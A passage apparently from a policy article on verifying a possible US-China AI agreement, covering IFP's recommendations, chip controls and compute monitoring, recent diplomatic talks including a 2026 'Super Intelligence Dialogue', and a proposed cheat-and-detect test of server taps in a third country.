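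IFP finds the letter's case plausible but uncertain, and recommends preparations that would be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small. It wants the government and industry to form a verification consortium, provide test beds, offer prizes and build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. It also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

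The same report recommends tighter controls on chips and calls for American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing. These are sensible precautions for a government that does not expect an agreement, but they may make China less willing to let American engineers near its servers. The monitoring could also help an agreement, because a country that cheated would have to evade American intelligence as well as the taps.

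The United States and China held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

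The next exchange is due by November, and it is unclear whether verification equipment will be on the agenda. As a modest first project, the two sides could agree on one claim to verify, such as that a server has run only a particular public model, and each bring their own tap to a test site in a third country. The teams could then take turns trying to cheat each other.
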